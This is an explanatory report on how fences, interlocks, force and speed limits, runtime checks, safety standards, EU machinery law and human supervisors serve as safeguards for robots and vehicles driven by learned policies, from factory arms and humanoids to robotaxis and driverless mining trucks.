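# Human Oversight and Hard-Coded Rules as Safeguards for AI-Driven Robots and Vehicles

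## How AI-driven machines are controlled and where safeguards attach

An AI-driven robot or vehicle is a machine whose movements come at least partly from a learned policy, a controller that got its behaviour from data or trial and error rather than from written instructions. Older factory robots repeat a path that an engineer set point by point. That approach fails for an arm that packs mixed parcels or for a driverless taxi, because nobody can specify every parcel or junction in advance. A learned policy handles variety far better, but engineers cannot read through it, as they could a written program, and work out what it will do in a new situation.

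Manufacturers therefore add safeguards around the policy. They write hard-coded rules, which are limits or instructions that the machine applies whatever the policy proposes, and they employ people to watch, stop, correct or advise the machine. They can also train the policy further to behave more safely. How far such training could replace the rules and the people is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what happens inside the machine several times a second.

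### One cycle, from sensors to motion

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the control of a robot as a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, software turns the measurements into an estimate of what is where, a model selects an action, a controller converts the action into commands, and motors move the body. The movement changes the scene, and the sensors measure it again. Different faults can cause the same failure. If a gripper closes on nothing, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the command late, and each fault needs a different fix.

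For road vehicles, engineers traditionally split the loop into separate programs. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division. A perception module locates the vehicle and identifies the objects around it, and a prediction module estimates where those objects will go. Planning software then chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, draws a collision-free path for it, and sets the speed along that path. A control module steers, accelerates and brakes so that the vehicle follows the path at that speed.

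Learned components now handle most of that chain in a robotaxi. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes how Waymo's own system is laid out. One learned component combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to identify objects and their properties. Another, a vision-language model trained on pictures and text together, handles scenes where the car needs to understand what is happening. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lane may be physically clear, but the model can contribute a signal to turn round or take another route. Both components feed a learned decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then checks those trajectories. Tesla and Wayve describe their driving systems in similar terms, according to Understanding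 AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

In a robot arm, a single model can handle everything from camera image to movement. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, presents one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. The inputs are up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the positions of the joints, and text such as "open the fridge door", which either another learned model or a human coach can supply. The output is a block of 50 future steps. Most of the company's arms run at 50 steps a second, so a block covers one second, and the arm carries out 15 or 25 of the steps before the model computes a new block. Only the last step uses conventional engineering, a simple controller that drives each joint towards its target according to the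 remaining error and how fast that error is changing.

At 50 steps a second, the model starts from fresh images only every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and Ai and colleagues train it to tolerate a further computing delay of up to 0.24 seconds. Even without that delay, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 to 75 centimetres between updates. Any function that must react faster has to sit below the model, in the controller or the hardware. The same applies to road vehicles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so the car needs a separate component to brake for a child, even if it uses such a model to interpret unusual scenes like a burning car.

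### Where safeguards attach

Some safeguards work outside the control loop. A fence around a robot or a closed road in a mine keeps people away from the machine, so that the policy's mistakes don't injure them. Other safeguards act between the policy and the motors, where engineers can limit speed, force and reach or cut the power. Before a plan reaches that stage, checks can compare the proposed path or task with a set of constraints. When software does this during operation and can change or block the action, it is called a runtime filter. A person may watch the machine and intervene, or may wait elsewhere until it sends a request. Developers can also change the learned model itself, which affects what the machine proposes.

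Real products mix these, and they separate rules from models less clearly than the diagram does. Waymo describes its validation layer as a "hard backstop" that tests each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. It also says the layer is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty. The limits may be fixed while part of the system that applies them is learned, in which case the backstop can share some of the weaknesses it is meant to catch.

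Google DeepMind also recommends several layers of safeguards for its robot models. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a model that runs on the robot itself, advises developers to add a reasoning model for dangers that depend on meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the company's newest reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the equivalent feature in an earlier generation "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In engineering, a safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, and its makers build it to a stated level of reliability. A learned stop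 would usually do the same thing as a safety function, but the hardware-specific mechanisms are important because nobody has committed to a figure for how often a learned stop may fail.

### What the people do

Gao and colleagues use the term "intervention authority" to describe who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. "Human oversight" covers all the different ways people hold that authority.

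A person may have to approve each action before it happens, as when a remote operator approves a manoeuvre that a vehicle has proposed. The machine can't act without approval, so an inattentive approver causes delay rather than danger, but one who approves everything is no safeguard. The method suits whole tasks and manoeuvres. Nobody could approve each output of a model like π0.7, which produces a new block of movements two or three times a second.

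By contrast, when a supervisor is in the vehicle or beside the machine, the machine acts unless the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor's attention lapses, errors go uncorrected. This arrangement also occupies a person for as long as the machine runs.

The arrangement that needs the fewest human hours is for the machine to work alone and request help only when it reaches something it cannot handle. One person can then serve many machines, but the machine must be able to detect when it is in trouble. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's uncertainty is unlikely to flag every dangerous situation, and that a machine that asks too readily can overwhelm its operators and add delay. In driverless fleets, this arrangement is called remote assistance. A distant person supplies information or a confirmation, and the vehicle still does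 the driving. Shi and colleagues class it as remote driving if the person's input goes straight to the steering, brakes and accelerator.

### Driving levels, operating limits and the minimal risk condition

The ISO/SAE standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as SAE J3016, defines who is supposed to do what in road vehicles by sorting driving automation into six levels.

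| Level | Name | Who drives | Who takes over if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human; the system steers or controls speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Human supervises; the system steers and controls speed | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System, within its operating limits | A person who must be ready to respond |
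| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, within its operating limits | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System |

The levels describe roles that follow from the design, and ISO/SAE state that people may not fulfil them. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A level therefore doesn't measure how safe a car is or whether anyone is paying attention. It applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a village. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only momentarily.

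An automated vehicle's operating limits, which the standard calls the operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed its driving system. They might confine a Level 4 taxi to one mapped city centre, or a Level 3 feature to dense motorway traffic. When a vehicle cannot continue safely, because it has reached these limits or suffered a fault, it brings itself to a stable state, usually a stop, called the minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system must do this unaided, even after a complete power failure. At Level 3 the person takes over, and if that person does not respond, the vehicle may do no more than stop in its lane. The UN's guidance on automated driving uses the related term "mitigated risk conditions", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation.

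### Hazards that depend on meaning, and situations nobody trained for

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a heavy load, a hazard. A hazard can cause harm once a person is exposed to it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes how the international standard ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery*, models risk as a chain from hazard to exposure to harm.

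Roboticists have good mathematical descriptions of hazards involving distance, speed and force. Sinha and colleagues formally define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of physical states. If *x* represents the positions, speeds and forces of the robot and its surroundings, and *F* is the set of forbidden combinations, the robot is safe as long as *x* stays outside *F*. A controller can check a rule of this form many times a second.

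A robot arm carrying a cup of water over an open laptop poses a semantic hazard, one that depends on what things are and mean. In this example from *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026), the arm touches nothing, and the same path with an empty cup would be harmless. A shelf between the cup and the laptop would remove most of the danger. Sinha and colleagues add the examples of a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry in the hand of a one-year-old, and they consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. They also see no sharp border between semantic and physical hazards, since the spilled water ultimately does physical damage.

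Some researchers try to express hazards that depend on what the objects are as geometry. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to name pairs of objects that must not come into certain positions, then mark the dangerous region in space so that ordinary obstacle avoidance can steer round it. That region can be checked like any other geometry, but the protection depends on how well the model names the pairs.

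Learned components are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets in use. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points to the persistent difficulty of getting models that learned in simulation to act as intended in the physical world. Google DeepMind lists limited ability on tasks outside the training data as a known limitation of its on-device model. Such shifts are routine because of the long tail, the great number of situations that are each rare but together common. If ten thousand different oddities each turn up once in a million miles, a car will meet one of them every hundred miles on average.

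### The claim about scale

The argument for training starts with the long tail of rare situations. In a statement published by Physical Intelligence, a robotics firm that packs online orders calls traditional automation too rigid for the variety of items and packaging, and credits vision-language-action models with improving "with data scale rather than engineering hours". Applied to safety, the argument is that each new hazard needs an engineer to write a rule, each new site needs its own fences and limits, and the hours of supervision grow with the number of machines. Training is expensive too, but one improvement reaches the entire fleet in a software update. In Waymo's training cycle, software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, generates better alternatives, and uses them to retrain the automated driver for every car. The claim tested here is that rules and supervision scale worse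 than training.

This argument is plausible, but several parts of it need checking. The packing firm was writing about throughput and reliability, not injuries. A software speed cap can be copied to ten thousand vehicles as easily as a retrained model. A retrained model can also spread a new mistake to all of them, which is one reason Waymo releases a new version only after simulation and a safety review. Adapting a model to a new machine also takes additional examples. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 to adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot. On two robots that were new to it, the model's success rate reached 53.3% and 75.6%, against 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. Those gains show rapid progress in skill, but the success rates would still be unacceptable for a safeguard.

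### Three questions for any safeguard

Gao and colleagues observe that detecting a danger prevents harm only if a timely and feasible intervention follows. We can therefore assess any safeguard, whether a fence, a filter, a supervisor or a training method, by asking whether the hazard can be measured, whether there is a safe state to fall back to, and whether there is time to act.

Safeguards are easier to design for a fenced robot cell than for a robot holding a cup of water above a laptop. When a person opens the cell's gate, a switch detects it, and stopping the arm is harmless in most jobs. The designer can also set the fence far enough back for the arm to stop in time. With the cup, no distance sensor detects the danger, and stopping the arm leaves the water above the laptop. The robot would need a clear surface on which to put the cup down.

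Even with perfect measurements, there may be too little time to act. A robot may be well inside its permitted area but already moving too fast to stop before the edge. A taxi at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it travels about 140 metres while a remote adviser takes ten seconds to understand the scene. That adviser is too slow to help a moving car but may be well suited to helping a stationary one.

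## Fences, stops and force limits for industrial robots

Factories used fences, switches, scanners and brakes to protect people from robots long before robots were trained on data. These safeguards respond to distance, speed and force, and they work the same way whether the arm follows a fixed program or a learned policy. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out how to design them. The current edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, dates from February 2025. ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, and ISO has merged most of it into ISO 10218.

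The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will govern industrial robots in the EU from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must first design hazards out, then guard against those that remain, and then warn users about any risk that is left. For a robot arm, this means making the arm lighter and rounding its edges before adding a fence, and adding a fence before relying on a warning sign.

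### Guards, interlocks and stops

In the simplest robot cell, the arm stands inside a fence whose panels can only be removed with tools. People enter through a gate with an interlock, a switch that sends the robot a stop command when the gate opens and prevents it from starting while the gate is open. If a person could reach the arm before it stopped, the Regulation also requires a lock that holds the gate shut until the danger has passed. A broken interlock must have the same effect as an open gate. Designers usually achieve this by letting current flow only while the gate is shut, so a cut wire also stops the robot.

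Opening the gate triggers a protective stop. The controller can cut power to the motors at once, stop the arm and then cut the power, or stop the arm and leave the power on. Industrial arms normally have spring-loaded brakes that clamp the joints when the power fails, so an arm without power stays where it is, and nearly every safeguard for robot arms relies on this.

An arm that stays powered can resume work sooner, but it could also move while someone is standing beside it. A function called monitored standstill continuously checks that the joints are still and cuts the power if one moves. This lets a worker step in, load a part and step out without a full restart.

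The emergency stop is the red button that people press when something goes wrong. Under the Regulation, it must latch when pressed, and releasing it must permit a restart but not cause one. It must also supplement other safeguards, not replace them. This makes sense because an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre if someone takes one second to notice a problem and reach the button.

Sometimes a technician has to stand inside the fence while the robot moves, for instance to teach it new positions. The technician then holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot moves only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch, since a frightened person may do either. A separate function limits the arm's speed to 250 millimetres a second during this work.

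### What PL d and SIL 2 mean

Engineers use two scales to specify how reliable the hardware behind these functions must be. Performance levels (PL) run from a to e, and safety integrity levels (SIL) for machinery run from 1 to 3. Both are based mainly on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act, as when a relay's contacts weld together and the motors keep their power after someone opens the gate. PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At one in a million, a robot running continuously would average one such failure about every 114 years.

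*The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions guide by ISO robotics committee member Matthias Umbreit, gives the following defaults from the new ISO 10218-2.

| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
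| Enabling switch | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest requirement in the table, which fits its role as a backup.

The 2011 edition of the standard required PL d with a "category 3" design, which normally means two independent channels, so that no single fault can disable the function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists about the draft revision, gives an alternative: SIL 2 with a failure probability below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, without the category 3 requirement. For one robot, that limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 260 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night could have nearly four a year and still meet the limit. Few of these failures would injure anyone, because a person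 would also have to depend on the function before somebody noticed the fault.

These probabilities do not cover bad design choices. A PL d scanner that watches the wrong part of the floor protects nobody.

### Keeping a distance without a fence

A robot cell doesn't need a fence. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that "cell" only means that safeguards protect people from the robot, and that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can provide this protection. Roberta Nelson Shea leads the ISO working group responsible for the standard.

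One such method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps enough distance between robot and person for the robot to stop before they touch. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the smallest permissible distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
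- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is how far a part of the body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), most installations do not measure how fast people walk. Designers of these installations assume a speed of 1.6 metres a second.

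Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly, 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 metres while braking. Together they cover 0.89 metres. If the designer adds 0.10 metres for intrusion and 0.06 metres for the two position errors, the system has to start reacting when the person is 1.05 metres away.

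More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking, so a robot that stops quickly needs much less room. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the same calculation to an arm with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, and gets 0.236 metres, not counting intrusion or the uncertainty in the person's position. The arm's stated speed of 5 metres a second looks wrong, since stopping from that speed within 5 centimetres would take a deceleration of about 25 times gravity. The figures do fit an arm moving at 1 metre a second, which gives a distance of 0.22 metres, about a quarter of the 0.89 metres in the first example.

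Designers often add an outer zone so that the robot slows before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed when nobody is in either field and stops when someone enters the protective field. When the nearest person is in the warning field at distance *d*, the robot runs at (*d* − *d₀*)/(*d₁* − *d₀*) of its normal speed, where *d₀* and *d₁* are the boundaries of the protective and warning fields. With boundaries at 1.05 and 2.05 metres, the robot runs at half speed when the nearest person is 1.55 metres away.

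All this slows production. If a worker spends a fifth of the shift 1.55 metres from an arm that is always busy, output falls by a tenth, even without full stops. The loss depends on where people stand, so the same paper proposes using cameras to build heatmaps of workers' positions, redrawing the zones to suit, and then comparing the old and new layouts for cycle time, cost and floor space.

Better sensing can recover some of the loss. A light curtain detects only that somebody has crossed a line, so the robot must stop even if that person stays far away from it. With continuous tracking, a robot can keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The tracking then has to be as reliable as the stop that depends on it, which is a much stricter requirement than working well in a demonstration.

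The walking speed is also an assumption. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds of the first example and reaches the arm before it stops.

### When contact is allowed

Unlike separation monitoring, power and force limiting permits contact, as long as the arm moves slowly enough that a collision stays within tabulated limits on force and pressure, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains. The standards distinguish transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm clamps the body part against something.

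To find a speed limit for free contact, engineers model the body part as a mass on a spring. Let *v* be the speed at which robot and person approach each other, *k* the stiffness of the body part and *F* the greatest force the limits permit. The masses of the two combine into a "reduced mass" μ, where 1/μ = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body part). At the moment of contact, the energy available to compress the tissue is ½μ*v*². A spring that reaches force *F* has absorbed *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives

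v = F/√(μk)

Under ISO/TS 15066, the effective mass of a robot is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The table shows the formula applied to that arm, using the specification's values for clamping force, stiffness and mass. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the values for the face.

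| Body part | Force F | Stiffness k | Effective mass | Reduced mass μ | Speed v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 3.1 kg | 0.14 m/s |

ISO/TS 15066 permits twice as much force in a brief blow to the hand or chest as in clamping, which doubles the allowable speeds to 1.36 metres a second for the hand and 0.63 for the chest. There is no such allowance for the face, and designers should prevent contact with it wherever practicable.

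The hand tolerates a faster robot arm than the chest does, although its tissue is stiffer, because it is light and the arm knocks it aside. A hand caught against a tabletop cannot move away, so it has to absorb the energy of the full 10 kilograms of moving mass. At 140 newtons, the formula then allows only about 0.16 metres a second. Designers of these cells therefore spend much of their effort removing places where the arm could trap someone.

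The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. Pain starts well before injury, so the limits include a safety margin. But because the study tested healthy adults, and ISO 10218 likewise applies to workplaces that exclude the public, designers have no good reason to assume that the same limits protect a toddler or a frail patient.

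Slow movement also delays production. Ignoring acceleration, an arm takes about 0.7 seconds to travel a metre at 1.5 metres a second, and about 1.6 seconds at the chest limit of 0.63 metres a second. A cell can reduce this delay by combining both methods, running the arm fast while people are far away and slowing it to a contact-safe speed when someone comes close. *Safe physical HRI* works towards a single treatment of the two methods.

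### Why these safeguards suit learned policies

These safeguards work without any information about the policy's goal. If a model misreads a scene and commands the arm to swing towards a worker at 2 metres a second, a separate safety controller detects from the joint sensors and the scanner that the speed or distance is outside its limit, and stops the arm. It would do the same if a programmer had mistyped a coordinate. Similarly, distribution shift in the model's camera images does not affect a gate switch. Engineers can therefore argue that the cell is safe without analysing the neural network.

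The safety controller in the separation example is also fast enough, because it reacts in 0.1 seconds and doesn't have to wait for a model like π0.7 to finish a block of movements.

Designers have to be more careful with their assumptions when a learned policy controls the robot. *Safe physical HRI* bases the stopping distance on the highest speed measured during unrestricted motion, which is reasonable for an arm that repeats the same path. A learned policy may move the arm faster than it did in any test, so the designer should calculate with a speed limit that a safety function enforces. The fence likewise has to allow for every position the arm can physically reach, except those that a certified limit prevents it from entering.

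With limits like these in place, a developer can often retrain the policy without changing the safeguards. But under the Machinery Regulation, a software change that the manufacturer did not plan counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new guards that require changes to its safety controls. Retraining an arm to use a cutting tool could qualify, though retraining it to pack a different brand of cereal probably would not.

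### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions from the robot. The new edition requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea, though many were already implicit in the old text. The contents list of ISO (2025) includes functions for limiting speed, stopping time and stopping distance. A designer needs these quantities for the separation formula. Nelson Shea expects every robot manufacturer to have gaps to fill.

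ISO also divided robots into two classes. Class I is for weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and the standard includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. Safety controls for Class I robots usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions. Most industrial robots are in Class II, which keeps the stricter requirements. For complete cells, the new edition largely drops the blanket requirement for PL d and category 3. Designers can accept the default level for each function or justify another one with a more thorough risk assessment.

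Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the two editions clause by clause. They describe the integration of ISO/TS 15066 as normative, meaning the parts ISO took over are now requirements of the standard itself. They also point to new cybersecurity requirements, which matter because a speed cap is of little use if an intruder on the factory network can raise it.

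ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that people can verify only a particular application as collaborative, not a robot alone. For example, a slow, padded arm may be harmless with a suction cup but dangerous with a screwdriver.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the new edition legal weight in Europe on 7 September 2026 by adding both parts to the list of harmonised standards. Authorities must presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The listing falls under the old Machinery Directive, though, and the same decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. The presumption therefore lasts about four and a half months unless the Commission lists the standards again under the new law. The April minutes of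 the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, record that the first list under the regulation was a priority.

### How EU law treats safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation allows machines to learn but restricts what they may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the machine's learning phase. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", its control system must also keep it within its "defined task and movement space". Under these rules, a packing robot could learn a better grip but could not raise its own speed cap.

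A manufacturer may also use machine learning for a safety function itself, for example by having a neural network recognise people in camera images and stop the robot. If such a function has self-evolving behaviour, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess it. Makers of conventional devices for detecting people can certify them without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. When a learned safety system is embedded in a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

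The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers neural networks that stop learning before they leave the factory, as most of those in products do. Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek, in an article published by Cristal Standards (2025), argues that it does, because their behaviour emerged from training and is hard to predict. This is a sensible view of the risk, but the text supports it less clearly, since the Regulation also refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of behaviour over the machine's life, which fits models that keep changing after sale. A cautious manufacturer would plan for the broader reading.

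A learned safety function is hard to certify at Performance Level d (PL d), which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from data on its components, but they have no comparable data for a neural network and may have to rely on testing. To show with 95% confidence that the network meets the limit, they would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot about 340 years, or a fleet of 1,000 about four months, and in principle they would have to repeat the test each time they retrained the network. Using a learned policy behind a conventional fence avoids this problem because the safety function doesn't depend on the policy.

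In July 2026, the European Union removed machinery from the direct high-risk regime of its AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

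### Sharp tools, unfamiliar objects and lost work

A force limit gives little protection against a blade. A force of 140 newtons spread over a square centimetre of skin is a firm push. The same force on a cutting edge 1 centimetre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide produces a hundred times the pressure. The standard sets separate pressure limits for this reason, but a robot that has to cut things will exceed them. The usual solution is to cover the edge or go back to keeping people at a distance.

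General-purpose robots are harder to assess. Nelson Shea defines a robot application as including the gripper, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces, and the designer assesses all of these together. A learned policy that can pick up anything has no fixed list of workpieces. An arm that passed its contact tests with a foam block may later pick up scissors at the same speed and force. Its owner can keep scissors out of the bin, or assume that every object is sharp and maintain the separation distance. Either way, the owner loses some of the generality that made the learned policy attractive. The legal requirement for a "defined task" is similarly difficult to apply to a household robot that follows spoken instructions, because it has no short list of tasks.

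Limits on speed, distance and force don't catch semantic hazards, which depend on what the objects are. A robot can hold a cup of water above a laptop without exceeding any of these limits. A fence would protect people from a robot that hands them knives blade first, but it would also stop the robot from handing them anything. Software that checks a learned controller's actions may catch some of these hazards, but only if it recognises the objects correctly.

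The safeguards interrupt production even when they work. Because its movements vary, a robot running a learned policy may reach a speed or zone limit more often than one running a fixed program, and each stop halts the line. Frequent stops tempt people to defeat the equipment, which is why the Regulation requires guards that are not easy to bypass. The new ISO 10218 also adds a "normal stop" for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, partly to keep workers from using the emergency button for routine stops.

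Another advantage of fixed cells is that the danger zone stays in one place, whereas the danger zone around a driverless truck in a mine or warehouse moves with the truck.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely than robot arms because they stay upright only while their motors constantly correct their balance. If an interlock cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the interlock was meant to protect. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 530 joules in a fall. In the collision model above, the limit for a brief blow to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The fall can release more than 300 times that energy, although a person standing nearby would not absorb all of it.

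A humanoid that falls when it loses power conflicts with ordinary machinery law. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to overturn and that an interruption of the power supply not lead to a hazardous situation. However, it allows emergency stops to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, so a humanoid could respond to a stop command by kneeling or sitting down before it cuts the power.

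A controlled descent needs working motors, sensors, batteries and balance software, but one of them may have failed when the descent is needed. The balance controller then becomes part of a safety function. If that controller is a learned policy, the manufacturer can no longer argue that the learned software is separate from the safety functions. On the broader reading of "self-evolving behaviour", a notified body would have to assess the controller. Until someone demonstrates such a descent at a stated reliability, it is safer to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

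ISO's proposal for a new standard notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, although companies already use such robots. Drafting of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work. By June 2026 ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft, which normally still has to go through a wider enquiry and a vote before publication.

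The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so homes, hospitals and shops are outside its scope. It covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into applications, which requires deciding how close people may stand to them.

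## Driverless trucks and mobile robots on closed sites

The danger zone around a driverless haul truck moves with the truck, so mine operators control the whole area in which the trucks drive. They decide who may enter, where the roads run and which vehicle may use them. Warehouses do something similar on a smaller scale, as do automated container ports, where driverless carriers work in yards closed to people on foot. A truck on such a site does not have to predict what cyclists will do and can manage with simple rules: stay on the assigned path, keep away from every known vehicle, and stop if the signal fails.

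### What the operator controls

ISO 17757 is the international standard for driverless mining machines. Its first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), defines an "autonomous operating zone" as an area where machines may run without drivers. A barrier or an electronic system controls how people and vehicles enter and leave the zone. The second edition (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024, is current.

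In Western Australia, where iron ore companies run large driverless fleets, the Department of Mines and Petroleum published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It advises planners to consider separate roads for staffed light vehicles and the location of fuel stations, workshops and lunch rooms, since these give people a reason to enter the driverless zone. Under the code, mines should also approve every change to the control system beforehand and log it.

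Each of these controls relieves the truck of a difficult judgement, but only as long as some assumption about the site holds.

| Control | What the truck need not work out | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Entry permissions | Whether a stranger may be on the road | People follow the entry procedure |
| Mapped routes | Where the road goes | The map, the ground and the drivers' knowledge agree |
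| Position units on staffed vehicles | What the object ahead is and where it is heading | Every vehicle has a working unit, switched on |
| A control room | Who goes first, and whether conditions are fit for driving | The operators know what it is like on the ground |

The position units matter most when a truck uses a learned model to detect objects. ISO lists four ways detection can fail: the system misses an object or detects it late, reports an object that is not there, gets an object's position wrong, or misclassifies it. A staffed vehicle that broadcasts its position stays visible to the control system in all four cases, but a worker on foot without a unit does not.

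### One truck's shift

At the start of a shift, a haul truck stands in a parking area with a green light flashing. In ISO's recommended scheme, this means a person is in control. Before the truck can drive itself, the system has to confirm that the brakes and steering have reached safe temperatures and pressures. The light then changes to flashing blue.

An operator in the control room assigns the truck to an excavator, and the control system gives it a path along the mapped roads. The operator may be at the mine or in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres from the iron ore mines of the Pilbara. The truck sounds its horn and sets off. It finds its position by satellite and motion sensors and steers and brakes itself, while other sensors scan for obstacles that are not on the map.

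A supervisor who needs to inspect a dump site asks for permission to drive in. The control system tracks the supervisor's vehicle and sets a "safety bubble" around it, a moving area that driverless trucks must keep out of. If a truck's path crosses the bubble, the truck waits until the bubble has moved away, then carries on.

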